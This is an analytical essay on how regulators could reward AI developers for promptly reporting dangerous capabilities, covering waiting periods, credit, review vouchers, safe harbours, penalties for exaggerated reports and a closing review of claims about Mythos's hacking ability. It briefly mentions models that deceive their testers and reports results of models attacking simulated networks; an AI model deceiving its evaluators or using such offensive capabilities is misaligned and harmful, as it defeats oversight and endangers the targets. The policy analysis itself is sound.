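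The leader would not lose two full months with every model, because its researchers could keep using the previous one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days in total. If only A had to wait and B kept to its old timetable, a delay of that size would be just enough to erase a four-month lead. B would then be advancing the frontier and would have to wait in turn, so the rule would tend to keep the two companies level.

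Lifland also used the AI Futures Project's modelling, so his estimates are not independent confirmation. He expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay. If no rival adopts the same rule, that would cut a four-month lead to a little under three months. Amodei has suggested the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure, but a company that lengthened its wait alone would lose more of its lead.

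Whether the reporter keeps its lead also depends on when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists several options, including the first saved version of a model, the final one, or any version similar enough to it. If an early version could start the wait for the whole model, a company that registered one two months before training ended would have finished a 60-day wait by the time the model was ready, while a competitor that registered only the final version would still have 60 days to wait. To prevent this, annawang favours giving each saved version its own waiting period, which starts when the developer files that version's digital fingerprint with an auditor. Training could continue in the meantime, because blocking it would let algorithmic improvements accumulate and encourage developers to save fewer versions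 for testing.

A different rule would bar models above a fixed level of capability from helping with AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers both this kind of freeze and waiting periods. A freeze would be worse for the leader than a waiting period. Under a waiting period, both companies use models of the same age, so A's researchers always have a more capable assistant than B's. Under a freeze, B's assistants eventually reach the same capability limit as A's, and A loses that part of its advantage.

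Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a model to be on public sale for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use in building the next one. This rule would reduce secrecy, but it would make a company's research depend on its ability to keep a product on the market. If only days on sale counted, the 19 days that Fable 5 spent offline in June would have extended only Anthropic's wait. Rivals could also study the leader's newest model during the 90 days, although Patel would allow companies to make public models refuse advanced AI research.

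OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal on the day Amodei published his. According to VandeHei and Allen, the proposal calls for shared limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The leading company would again be the first to reach a threshold and have to stop. It would keep its lead if every company had to produce its own proof and took equally long to do so, but could lose it if followers could reuse its proof.

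David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's plan imposes fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small companies cannot. This objection is fair for audits and risk assessments but weaker for the waiting period, which applies to frontier models and most hinders companies that rely on their newest models for research. As of early December, Congress had not turned any of these ideas into law.

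### The cost that equal treatment leaves

A keeps its four-month lead but doesn't recover the revenue it lost during six months of waiting. B loses revenue too, but that doesn't compensate A. A's lead may become more valuable, however. Patel observes that as AI progress speeds up, the same number of months represents a larger gap in capability.

Suppose that pausing alone would cost A 90, with 60 from the delay itself and 30 from losing customers and ground to B, so the reward for reporting would have to exceed 90. A joint pause removes the 30 and leaves the same cost of 60 as in the earlier reward calculation, where a 25% chance that a rival would soon report lowered the necessary reward to 45. In this example, equal restrictions halve the reward needed, and the authority has to provide the remaining 45 by other means.

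## What is credit, extra time or lighter regulation worth to the first reporter?

An authority could use priority credit, extra time or lighter regulation to make up part of the revenue that the first reporter loses even when all developers face the same restrictions. These rewards help little unless they are large compared with the loss.

### How much money is at stake

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which averages about $185 million a day. Restricting one new model would stop only part of that, because customers would keep paying for the older ones. If the new model would add 10%, which is a guess, the restriction would hold back $18.5 million a day. Some of that money would have gone on computing or would arrive later anyway.

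On that assumption, holding the model back for 90 days costs about $1.7 billion. With equal restrictions and a 25% chance that a rival will soon report the same capability, the reward has to cover three quarters of the cost, or about $1.25 billion. Even if that chance were 75%, the reward would have to exceed $400 million.

### The priority rule in science

Priority credit costs an authority almost nothing, and scientists compete hard for it. The priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it, however close others were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) defends the rule as a way of spreading resources across research programmes so that society benefits most. A second discovery of the same fact usually adds little, so it makes some sense to reward only the first.

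This defence only partly fits capability findings. When a second developer reports a hacking capability, the authority learns that another model has it. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, also objects that the rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's work, which is how they learn whether a result is reliable. An authority would want such a check before restricting several companies, so it should also credit developers that confirm or refute a rival's finding.

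The credit a runner-up loses is hard to measure, because scientists often abandon a project once somebody has beaten them to it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) avoids this problem by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists usually deposit a structure soon after submitting a paper about it, and the archive keeps the deposit hidden for two to six months, until around the time of publication. If a second team deposited the same structure while the first team's deposit was still hidden, the two teams were in a race, usually without knowing it. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017 and compared the winners with the teams they had scooped.

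Hill and Stein found that scooped papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scooped papers still got 44% of the two competing papers' combined citations, whereas a strict priority rule would have given them none. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared, and it shrank to 4% among papers in the same journals. Scooped scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and the drop was 34% for novices.

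Scientists expect being scooped to be much more likely and more damaging than it is. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, compared with an estimate of 3% from the archive. They expected to lose 59% of their citations, which would leave the runner-up with only about 29% of the total. Priority credit can evidently motivate people more than its actual value warrants, at least until they learn that value.

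Reputation also affected how readers divided the credit. A prominent laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65% of the citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a prominent one got only 46%. A small AI developer could likewise report a capability weeks before Google and still get less attention. An official, dated acknowledgement would help settle who was first, though it couldn't make customers or journalists notice the report.

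### Credit for the first finding can mean a worse test

A scientist who takes longer over a project can improve it but risks losing the race. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, reason that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists will rush the most important work. To test this, they estimated each protein structure's potential from what a researcher would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Scientists completed structures at the 90th percentile of potential more than two months faster than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

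To test whether important proteins are simply harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups whose job was to deposit many kinds of structure and who cared less about publishing first. In those groups' work, quality fell less as potential rose. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment to do so. Hill and Stein estimate that these new experiments have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 a structure.

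Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated scientists competing for priority and found that they drifted towards smaller samples. If AI developers raced in the same way, the most alarming capabilities would get the most hurried tests. An error would also do more harm, because a poor test could stop several companies' work for months. Rewarding runners-up more reduced the problem in the simulation, but it would also give developers less reason to report early. Requiring a minimum number of attempts at each task, the closest equivalent to a minimum sample size in an AI evaluation, would be a better remedy.

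The authority can also record the date of a discovery first and give credit for it later. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman divide priority into disclosure, when a scientist releases the discovery, and validation, when others assess it. A marker could settle the date, and officials could wait to name the developer publicly until an outside team had confirmed the finding.

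### Does a company want credit for its own danger?

People who find software flaws already work partly for credit. The CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws, has a field for the finder's name, and companies such as Apple and Microsoft thank finders in their security notices. The companies generally expect the finder to report privately and allow time for a repair. The credit costs the company nothing, and the finder can show it to a future employer. O'Brien and colleagues based their clearing house for dangerous AI capabilities loosely on this practice.

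Most of these finders, however, get credit for flaws in somebody else's product. In April, for example, Anthropic got credit for the thousands of flaws that Mythos had found in other organisations' software. A developer that reports a danger in its own model may earn some respect for its candour, but, like a carmaker announcing a fault in its brakes, it will gain hardly any customers by doing so.

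Whether official credit attracts customers depends on the danger reported. A bank looking for flaws in its own systems may want a model that is good at hacking, so credit for reporting that capability would also advertise the model. Few buyers have a lawful use for help with making a pathogen, and credit for reporting that a model deceives its testers would put off almost any customer. Credit is therefore worth most for capabilities that developers already have commercial reasons to announce, and it may harm a developer that reports the kind it would most like to hide.

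Investors may take a dangerous capability as a sign of technical strength, but they can usually see that strength in a model's benchmark scores, and restricting the model will reduce sales. Credit is more likely to help with recruiting. Some researchers care a great deal about safety, and a record of prompt reports would help a company show them that it does too. Other engineers would rather work where their models reach the public. Either effect could be larger, so credit is not a reliable way to offset a billion-dollar loss.

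Credit could also encourage developers to build dangerous capabilities. A public list of the first companies to reach each one would look like a list of technical records, and a developer might train a model to get on it. Officials could reduce this risk by praising the speed and quality of the report, leaving out the model's score, and waiting until safeguards were in place. They should also let developers decline credit, since publicity wouldn't reward those that want anonymity. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to leave reporters' names out of reports to competitors suggests that some developers would want this.

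### Extra time for what?

The authority could give the first reporter more time to meet its legal duties, let it resume work sooner, or review another of its models more quickly. The following examples again assume that a new model brings in $18.5 million a day:

| Reward | Example | Rough value |
|---|---|---|
| **Longer compliance deadlines** | Two more months to complete paperwork that occupies 50 staff, each costing $1 million a year | At most $8 million |
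| **Earlier resumption** | The restricted model goes on sale 30 days before rivals' models | $555 million |
| **Faster review of a safer model** | Officials review a different model in 15 days instead of 30 | $280 million |

It is dangerous to give a developer more time to secure its model against theft or add safeguards to a version already on sale, and the developer would get that time however bad its finding was. Longer deadlines for routine documents, such as an annual transparency report, are harmless but worth too little to change a decision about a major model.

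Earlier resumption is worth much more to the reporter, but it is either unsafe or no reward. Suppose officials expect the necessary safeguards to take six months and promise to let the reporter resume after five. If the safeguards work by then, officials should lift the restriction for any developer that has them, not only the first to report. If they don't work, the public is exposed for a month to a model that officials consider too dangerous to sell.

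A restriction includes a margin for error because the tests may be wrong about the model. A company's honesty doesn't make the tests more accurate, so it isn't a reason for officials to waive part of that margin. Honesty might justify less checking of the company's paperwork, but not of the model, because a criminal who misuses the model can do just as much damage whoever reported the capability.

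A promise of early resumption would also reward developers for crossing the threshold. A developer could train a model slightly past it, report the model, and return to the market ahead of a more cautious competitor that had stayed below.

Officials could safely let the reporter go to the front of the queue once its safeguards are ready for testing. If they can examine only one company's safeguards at a time and each examination takes three weeks, going ahead of a rival saves the reporter three weeks, worth about $390 million, without lowering the standard its safeguards must meet. The rival waits longer only if its own safeguards are ready at the same time.

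### Faster review of a different product

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a rare childhood disease, it can give the company a priority review voucher. The company can use the voucher to get a faster review of another drug, normally with a target of six months instead of ten, or it can sell the voucher.

Companies buy and sell priority review vouchers, so a faster drug review has a market price. Jazz, an Irish drug company, sold one for $200 million and kept half of the net proceeds. BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M* called that price the highest in almost a decade. Salgaller's *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV* (2026) reported that the owners of another voucher agreed in February 2026 to sell it for $205 million. Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*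 reported another sale in April, and Egetis Therapeutics has since agreed to sell a voucher for $190 million.

The supply of vouchers was in doubt until Congress renewed the programme in February (Lowenstein Sandler, *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget*). BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) found that vouchers still sold for more than $150 million after the renewal, although a larger supply might have lowered prices.

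About $200 million for four months is a large sum to most drug companies, but Anthropic takes in that much in a little over a day. It would cover 11 days of lost sales from the hypothetical restricted model. A voucher for AI could be worth more than $200 million only because a few weeks of sales bring in more for a leading AI developer than for most drugmakers.

Vouchers have done less to encourage new drugs than one would expect from their prices. *Impact of the Priority Review Voucher Program on Drug Development for Rare Pediatric Diseases* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) found no increase in the rate at which eligible drugs entered clinical trials, although more of them then moved from the first phase of trials to the second. Many companies that won vouchers may not have needed the help. A study of 36 winning drugs by Liu and colleagues, summarised by RAPS, a society for regulatory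 professionals, found that the 26 with revenue figures earned an average of $363 million worldwide in the first year after approval. A reward for AI developers could likewise go to companies that would have reported without it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

A drug company gets its voucher when a drug is approved and nothing if the drug fails, whereas an AI developer would be rewarded for reporting a danger. The idea is still useful for AI because the reward applies to a different product. An authority could keep the dangerous model restricted and still speed up the review of a small model for translating documents, for example.

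A "different" model would need a strict definition. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of one model with different safeguards, so a voucher earned by reporting one should not apply to the other. It also should not apply to a smaller model trained on the restricted model's answers, unless tests showed that the smaller model had not acquired the dangerous capability.

A voucher for faster review is worth only as much as the wait it removes. American reviews before launch are voluntary and last up to 30 days, so a voucher would save little time. If Congress made reviews longer and compulsory, the voucher would be worth more, but officials would then have a reason to keep ordinary reviews slow so that it stayed attractive.

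Faster reviews can also lead to mistakes. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. More recently, the agency tried reviews of one to two months under a separate scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. RAPS's *Former OND head criticizes CNPV program* reports that Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called that timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". To speed up its review of the reporter's model, an AI authority would do better to add evaluators than to give the same evaluators less time.

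The newer scheme also shows why a developer might not trust such a promise. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA awarded 22 of these vouchers, but none after the commissioner who created them left in May. The health department says the pilot continues. A developer deciding whether to report a dangerous capability would want the reward written into law, so that a new official couldn't drop it.

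A small developer with no second model to review would benefit from being able to sell its voucher. But the obvious buyer would be a competitor in a hurry, which would get faster review without having reported anything and gain time on the reporter. Making vouchers non-transferable, as the FDA did in its newer scheme, is safer, although it makes them worth less.

### Six extra months for testing medicines on children

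Another American incentive for drug companies comes closer to rewarding unwelcome results. The FDA can send a company a written request that specifies studies of a drug in children and a deadline. The company may refuse, but if it does the studies as requested and files them on time, its existing protection from generic competition lasts six months longer. FDA's *Qualifying for Pediatric Exclusivity Under Section 505A* explains that the company earns the extension by complying with the request, even if the drug is not approved for children. The extension applies to every protected product the company sells with the same active ingredient, including versions for adults.

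Many companies responded, and *New Clinical Information and Physician Prescribing* describes a surge in studies and drug label changes. Duke Health's *Study Finds Safety Test Results on Children's Drugs Not Always Reaching Physicians* reports that between 1998 and 2004, manufacturers ran 253 studies that led to important label changes for 100 drugs. Some results were unfavorable to the drug. In one study, critically ill children who received the sedative propofol died at a higher rate than those who received standard sedatives, and propofol's label changed as a result.

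The reward often far exceeds the cost. In *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024) estimated that, for four cancer drugs, pediatric trials cost manufacturers an average of $39 million per drug and the extra six months of exclusivity brought in $309 million. Ruxolitinib's maker received the most, $741 million, although the trials did not lead to the drug's approval for use in children. Dasatinib's trials did lead to approval, and its maker received $389 million. The revenue depended on each drug's sales, not on what doctors learned about treating children.

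*Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) summarises a study of a larger sample of 54 drugs. The median net return was $176 million, or 680% of the investment, and 31 of the drugs proved safe and effective for children in at least one study. The researchers suggest replacing the extra months of exclusivity with a fixed award for each requested study, because patients and insurers pay for those months through higher prices. A reward that grew with revenue would also be a problem in AI, because the largest developers would get the most for identical information.

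Rewarding studies didn't ensure that doctors heard about the results. Journals published 54% of the studies that established a drug's safety and effectiveness in children but only 36% of those that led to a negative label change, according to Duke Health, although the FDA did post label changes on its website. An AI authority should make the reward conditional on both filing a report and sending the full results to everyone who needs them, including rivals' safety teams.

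A legal duty may also be more effective than a reward. The FDA can require some paediatric studies as well as reward companies for doing them, and Joseph (2017), in *Kid Tested, FDA Approved*, found that the requirements did more than the incentives to get trials done. Even so, many drugs still lacked paediatric studies, and many completed studies provided only weak evidence.

The company gets the same six months whatever it finds, so it has no reason to prefer an alarming result. A reward for the first AI developer to report a danger does create such a reason, because the developer gets it only for a bad result. The authority could instead make a flat payment for every completed test. In the earlier example, a developer with a duty to report expected to lose 2.5 by testing, so it would break even with a payment of 2.5 per test or 10 per bad result. With a one-in-four chance of a bad result,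 both cost the authority an average of 2.5 per test, but the flat payment gives the developer nothing extra for finding a danger.

The flat payment works only with an enforceable duty to report. Without one, a developer that had already seen a bad result would give up 2.5 by hiding it but avoid losing 40 from a restriction. The drug company is better off because a bad result in children usually leaves its sales to adults intact, and the reward comes from those sales. In AI, a bad result leads to restrictions on the product that would have earned the money. This is the main reason to doubt that the same kind of reward would persuade developers to report unwelcome findings voluntarily.

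### A race to file first

Generic drugs provide a clearer example of a race in which nobody has broken the law. Since 1984, American law has given 180 days without competition from other generics to the first generic company that challenges a brand-name drug's patents. That company can earn much of its profit in that period, before more companies enter and prices fall.

The reward had some success in encouraging generic companies to expose weak patents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002) that these companies had won 73% of the patent disputes that courts had decided.

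The reward also led people to camp outside an FDA building, in some cases for more than three weeks, to be first to hand in an application. The agency described the problem in its 2003 guidance and began treating everyone who filed on the first day as joint first. That removed the reason to camp, but several companies could then share the reward, leaving each with less.

A more expensive kind of gaming came after filing, when a brand-name company could pay the first challenger to drop its case and delay its generic. Other generic companies often had to wait for the first challenger's 180 days to end, so one deal could delay them all. The FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) estimated that settlements with payments kept generics off the market nearly 17 months longer than settlements without, costing consumers $3.5 billion a year. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that such payments could break antitrust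 law.

Brand-name companies also reduced the reward itself by selling their own generic version during the 180 days. In *Authorized Generic Drugs* (2011), the FTC found that this cut the first challenger's revenue in that period by 40 to 52%. A rival AI developer could similarly reduce the value of a head start, for example by cutting its prices just before the reporter's reviewed model went on sale.

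In AI too, rivals might pay a developer not to report a finding. If a report would cost each of three competitors $1.7 billion in lost sales, together they could offer the developer far more to keep quiet than an authority would pay it to report. They would first have to know about the finding, and the deal would probably be illegal, but they could disguise it as a purchase of computing power or a research partnership. An authority that used equal restrictions would need the power to examine large deals between frontier developers.

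Hemphill and Lemley (2011), in *Earning Exclusivity*, argue that a generic company should get the 180 days of exclusivity for defeating a patent, not just for filing first. An AI authority could follow the same principle by granting the reward only after it had confirmed the finding, and cancelling it if the developer then broke the restriction. But it should not copy the exclusive period, because letting the reporter be the only company to sell a dangerous capability would reward it with the sales that the restriction was meant to prevent.

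### Protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour protects people from legal liability or other penalties if they meet certain conditions. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, ask AI developers to promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of independent researchers who test their models in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow established best practice. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to clarify the law for people outside government who report dangerous capabilities.

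These proposals make discoveries by outsiders more likely, which puts some pressure on developers to report first. But they do little to ease a developer's fear of being sued over its own report. Kolt and colleagues' protection against liability arising from reports addresses that fear more directly. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, also ties protection to disclosure. It would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers published technical documentation and kept it up to date.

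The value of legal protection depends on how much reporting increases the developer's risk of losing in court. If reporting raises the chance of losing a $2 billion case from 5% to 15%, protection against that increase is worth $200 million. Protection would be worth more for worse findings, because they are more likely to lead to a lawsuit. Public credit, by contrast, loses value as the findings get worse.

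A broad immunity would be dangerous. Suppose a developer reported a model's hacking ability, later released the model with poor safeguards, and was immune from lawsuits when criminals used it against a hospital. The developer would have less reason to take care, and the hospital would bear the losses. Brundage and colleagues stress that safe harbours must avoid such a liability gap. A narrower rule would stop claimants from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove carelessness with other evidence. The reporter would then face about the same legal risk as if it had stayed silent, which is all the protection needs to achieve.

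Exempting the reporter from audits would be even worse, since it has just found a dangerous capability in its own model. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Officials could reasonably let the reporter file information once instead of separately with several agencies, which would save it some money while still giving each agency the same information.

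Protection from lawsuits is also a poor reward for reporting first. If only the first reporter had it, a second developer with the same dangerous capability would face the full legal risk of reporting and have more reason to stay quiet. Every developer that reports promptly should therefore get the narrow protection, even if a rival reported first.

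## Would a reward bring exaggerated reports, and could they be caught?

A developer rewarded for reporting a danger has a reason to make a modest danger sound serious, or to report one that doesn't exist. A report is exaggerated if the developer knowingly overstates a capability or the harm it could do. A good scheme would treat honest mistakes differently, such as when a developer misreads its own tests.

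### Three reasons to exaggerate

A developer might exaggerate to win the reward, to hold its rivals back, or to advertise its model. Officials can take back a reward, but they can't undo the other two gains:

| Motive | What the report has to achieve | What happens if officials later reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Winning the reward** | Officials accept the finding | The developer loses the reward |
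| **Holding rivals back** | Rivals stop work or postpone a launch | Rivals don't get the lost time back |
| **Advertising a powerful model** | Customers and investors hear about it | The publicity has already had its effect |

Reporting a capability also brings restrictions on the reporter, which weakens the temptation to lie for the reward. In the earlier example, restrictions cost 60, and a reward just above 45 was enough to get an honest developer to report if it saw a one-in-four chance that a rival would report the same capability. If the capability doesn't exist, no honest rival will report it, so a developer that stays silent faces no restriction. If it lied, it would collect about 45 and lose 60. Lying for the reward pays mainly when the restriction costs the liar little. The liar might report a failed model that it never meant to sell, or a harmless one that will pass the safety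 tests quickly.

A firm can profit from holding rivals back even without a reward. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts competitors so much that the market price rises by more than the firm's average cost. In a standard example from American coal mining, small mine owners accused large mechanised companies of agreeing with the miners' union on high wages for the whole industry. The large companies had to pay those wages too, but needed fewer miners per ton of coal.

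A market leader could use a freeze in the same way. Suppose A sells the best model today and B is about to launch a better one. A six-month freeze on new models costs A 60 by delaying its own next model, but saves it 90 in customers who would have left for B. A gains 30 without a reward, and 75 with a reward of 45. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers that are ahead might dishonestly trigger pauses for this purpose.

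A developer behind the leader would prefer all developers to restart at the same time after a pause, because that erases the leader's lead. Alaga and Schuett think such a developer might try to trigger a pause if developers hire different auditors, whose thresholds may not match. It could then choose the strictest auditor and fail on purpose.

A follower might do better still by reporting on the leader's model. In June, an order took Fable 5 off the market, and Anthropic traced the order to a report from Amazon. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and had little reason to want that result, but a less friendly company could cause the same damage and lose nothing. The authority should investigate such reports but reward developers only for findings about their own models.

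Even without a reward, a developer has a motive to exaggerate a capability as advertising, since it can get publicity by issuing a press release. Official credit could strengthen that motive, because a government's statement is more persuasive than the company's own.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let *g* be everything a developer gains from a false report that officials accept, after subtracting the cost of its own restriction. Officials expose the lie with probability *p* and then impose a penalty *F*. If exposure also wipes out the gain, the lie is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* on average, so it doesn't pay when

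*F* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If a lie gains the developer *g* = 200 and officials catch it with probability *p* = 60%, the penalty must exceed about 133 to deter lying. If officials catch only one lie in five, it must exceed 800, and if they catch nine in ten, it must exceed only about 22. If a lie is exposed too late to undo the gain, because rivals have already lost months of work, the penalty must exceed *g*/*p*, or about 333 when *p* is 60%.

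Honest findings can also fail when another team tries to reproduce them. That team may use different tools, allow the model fewer tokens, or be less skilled at drawing out what it can do. Suppose 30% of honest reports fail for these reasons and the authority imposes the penalty of 133 every time. An honest reporter then expects to lose 0.3 × 133 ≈ 40, which nearly cancels a reward of 45.

Raising the reward to compensate honest reporters also makes lying more attractive. That calls for a larger penalty, which again deters honest reporters. Suppose the reward makes up 45 of the 200, a developer loses it whenever replication fails, and honest reporters must still come out 45 ahead on average. The reward then has to rise to 152 and the penalty to about 205 before neither needs to rise further.

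A better rule would withdraw the reward whenever a finding fails but impose a penalty only for bad faith. Some liars would escape the penalty, because officials will sometimes show that a report was false without being able to prove that the developer knew it. If they can prove it half the time, the penalty must rise from 133 to about 267. But honest reporters would face much less risk. Even if officials wrongly found bad faith in one honest failure in 20, an honest reporter's expected penalty would be only 0.3 × 0.05 × 267, or about 4.

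Evidence of bad faith would come mostly from the developer's own records. Officials might find earlier tests with much lower scores, or find that the developer had reported its best run out of a hundred as typical. The authority should therefore require any developer that reports a capability to hand over dated records of every run and certify that they are complete.

### Safety petitions against generic medicines

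Drug companies in the United States have long been able to delay competitors by raising safety concerns. Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to act on a drug's safety or effectiveness, and makers of brand-name drugs have used these petitions against generics awaiting approval. They typically ask for more tests or question whether the body absorbs the generic at the same rate as the original. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) notes that delaying a generic by even a few months can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

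*Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier, 2018) reports that the FDA denied 92% of the citizen petitions filed against pending generics between 2011 and 2015, and 98% of those filed within six months of the end of a patent or other exclusive right. Bayer filed one the day before its patent on Mirena, a contraceptive device, expired.

FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* gives a lower denial rate. Of the 265 petitions resolved between the 2008 and 2023 fiscal years, the agency denied 71% outright, granted 4%, and granted 22% in part. The two sources probably differ mainly in how they count the partial grants, because adding those to the denials brings the agency's figure for 2011 to 2015 to 93%.

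A denial doesn't prove that the petitioner lied, and the FDA found some merit in about a quarter of the petitions. But the late filings are hard to explain as concern for patients, since a company that knew of a real danger would have had good reason to raise it earlier. Even a hopeless petition could be profitable if it delayed approval of the generic while officials answered it. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that one company, ViroPharma, made 46 filings about a single drug, including 24 citizen petitions, and delayed generic competition at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The commission didn't sue until 2017, years after the filings had stopped, and the courts dismissed the case for that reason.

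Congress tried to stop the abuse in 2007. It barred the FDA from delaying a generic over a petition unless public health required it, set a deadline for answers, and let the agency summarily reject petitions meant mainly to cause delay. Yet the number of petitions rose, and Carrier found that the FDA had never summarily rejected one. To do so, officials had to show that the company's main purpose was delay and that the petition raised no valid issue on its face, which would be true of few petitions written by drug companies' lawyers and scientists. Carrier suggests judging petitions by their timing instead.

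In 2019 the FDA published a list of signs that a petition's main purpose was delay and promised to refer such cases to the Federal Trade Commission. It received only four petitions of this kind in the 2023 fiscal year, and none delayed an approval. The FDA thinks its guidance may have helped. Meeting the deadline, now 150 days, has taken staff away from other work, including petitions about real safety concerns.

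An AI authority could use timing in the same way. If a developer measured a capability in March and reported it in June, three days before a rival's launch, officials should ask why it waited. But the authority would have a harder job than the FDA. When a petition arrives, the FDA already has the generic company's test data and can approve the drug if the complaint is weak. Officials who receive an alarming report about one AI model may know very little about competing models.

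### When a false report costs nothing

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting software flaws, attract many worthless reports. In 2015, long before AI could write a convincing report in seconds, Facebook received more than 13,000 submissions and found only 526 valid, or about 4%.

AI has since made the problem worse. Curl is a free program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data. Its bounty paid more than $100,000 for reports of 87 real flaws from 2019 on. But by 2025 fewer than one report in 20 described a real flaw, and a small team of maintainers had to read them all. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, announced the end of the bounty, though the maintainers still wanted reports of flaws.

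There are too few frontier developers to swamp an authority like this with reports, and a report that restricts its own sender puts a burden on that sender. The nearest equivalent to a flood of reports would be constant requests for markers, which a developer might make on thin evidence if its marker also stopped its rivals. A marker should therefore restrict only the applicant.

Many of the people who sent worthless reports to curl were probably careless rather than dishonest, so a penalty for knowingly false reports would not have applied to them. An AI developer that doesn't seriously try to check an alarming result could do as much damage as one that lies. Requiring a minimum number of test runs would help against careless reports as well as rushed ones, and it is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on what the developer knew.

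### Did Anthropic exaggerate Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, people immediately argued about whether it was exaggerating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". He had a commercial interest in saying so, and within months OpenAI was limiting access to its own models because of their hacking ability.

Others with less at stake were also sceptical. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the demonstration had run with a browser's sandbox, an important layer of protection, switched off. He also argued that freely available models could already do some of the same things, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist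 Cal Newport pointed out that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 exploitable flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on a benchmark that Anthropic published, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and Newport considered this solid but ordinary progress.

Both critics relied partly on an experiment by AISLE, a security company, in which small, cheap models recognised flaws that Anthropic had presented as evidence of Mythos's skill. The small models had a much easier task than Mythos, because AISLE gave them the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, while Mythos started from whole programs. A reader of Newport's essay pointed this out by quoting AISLE's report, in which the company called its results an upper bound on what the small models could do unaided.

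Independent results arrived within a week. On 14 April, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discussed tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. Mythos also took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

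The fullest review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. For exploitation, it combines about 15 benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five). The intervals overlap slightly, but the jump over earlier models was real. One of the benchmarks that contributed most to that jump kept standard security protections on. This partly answers Marcus's objection, although the benchmark didn't require a model to escape the browser's sandbox.

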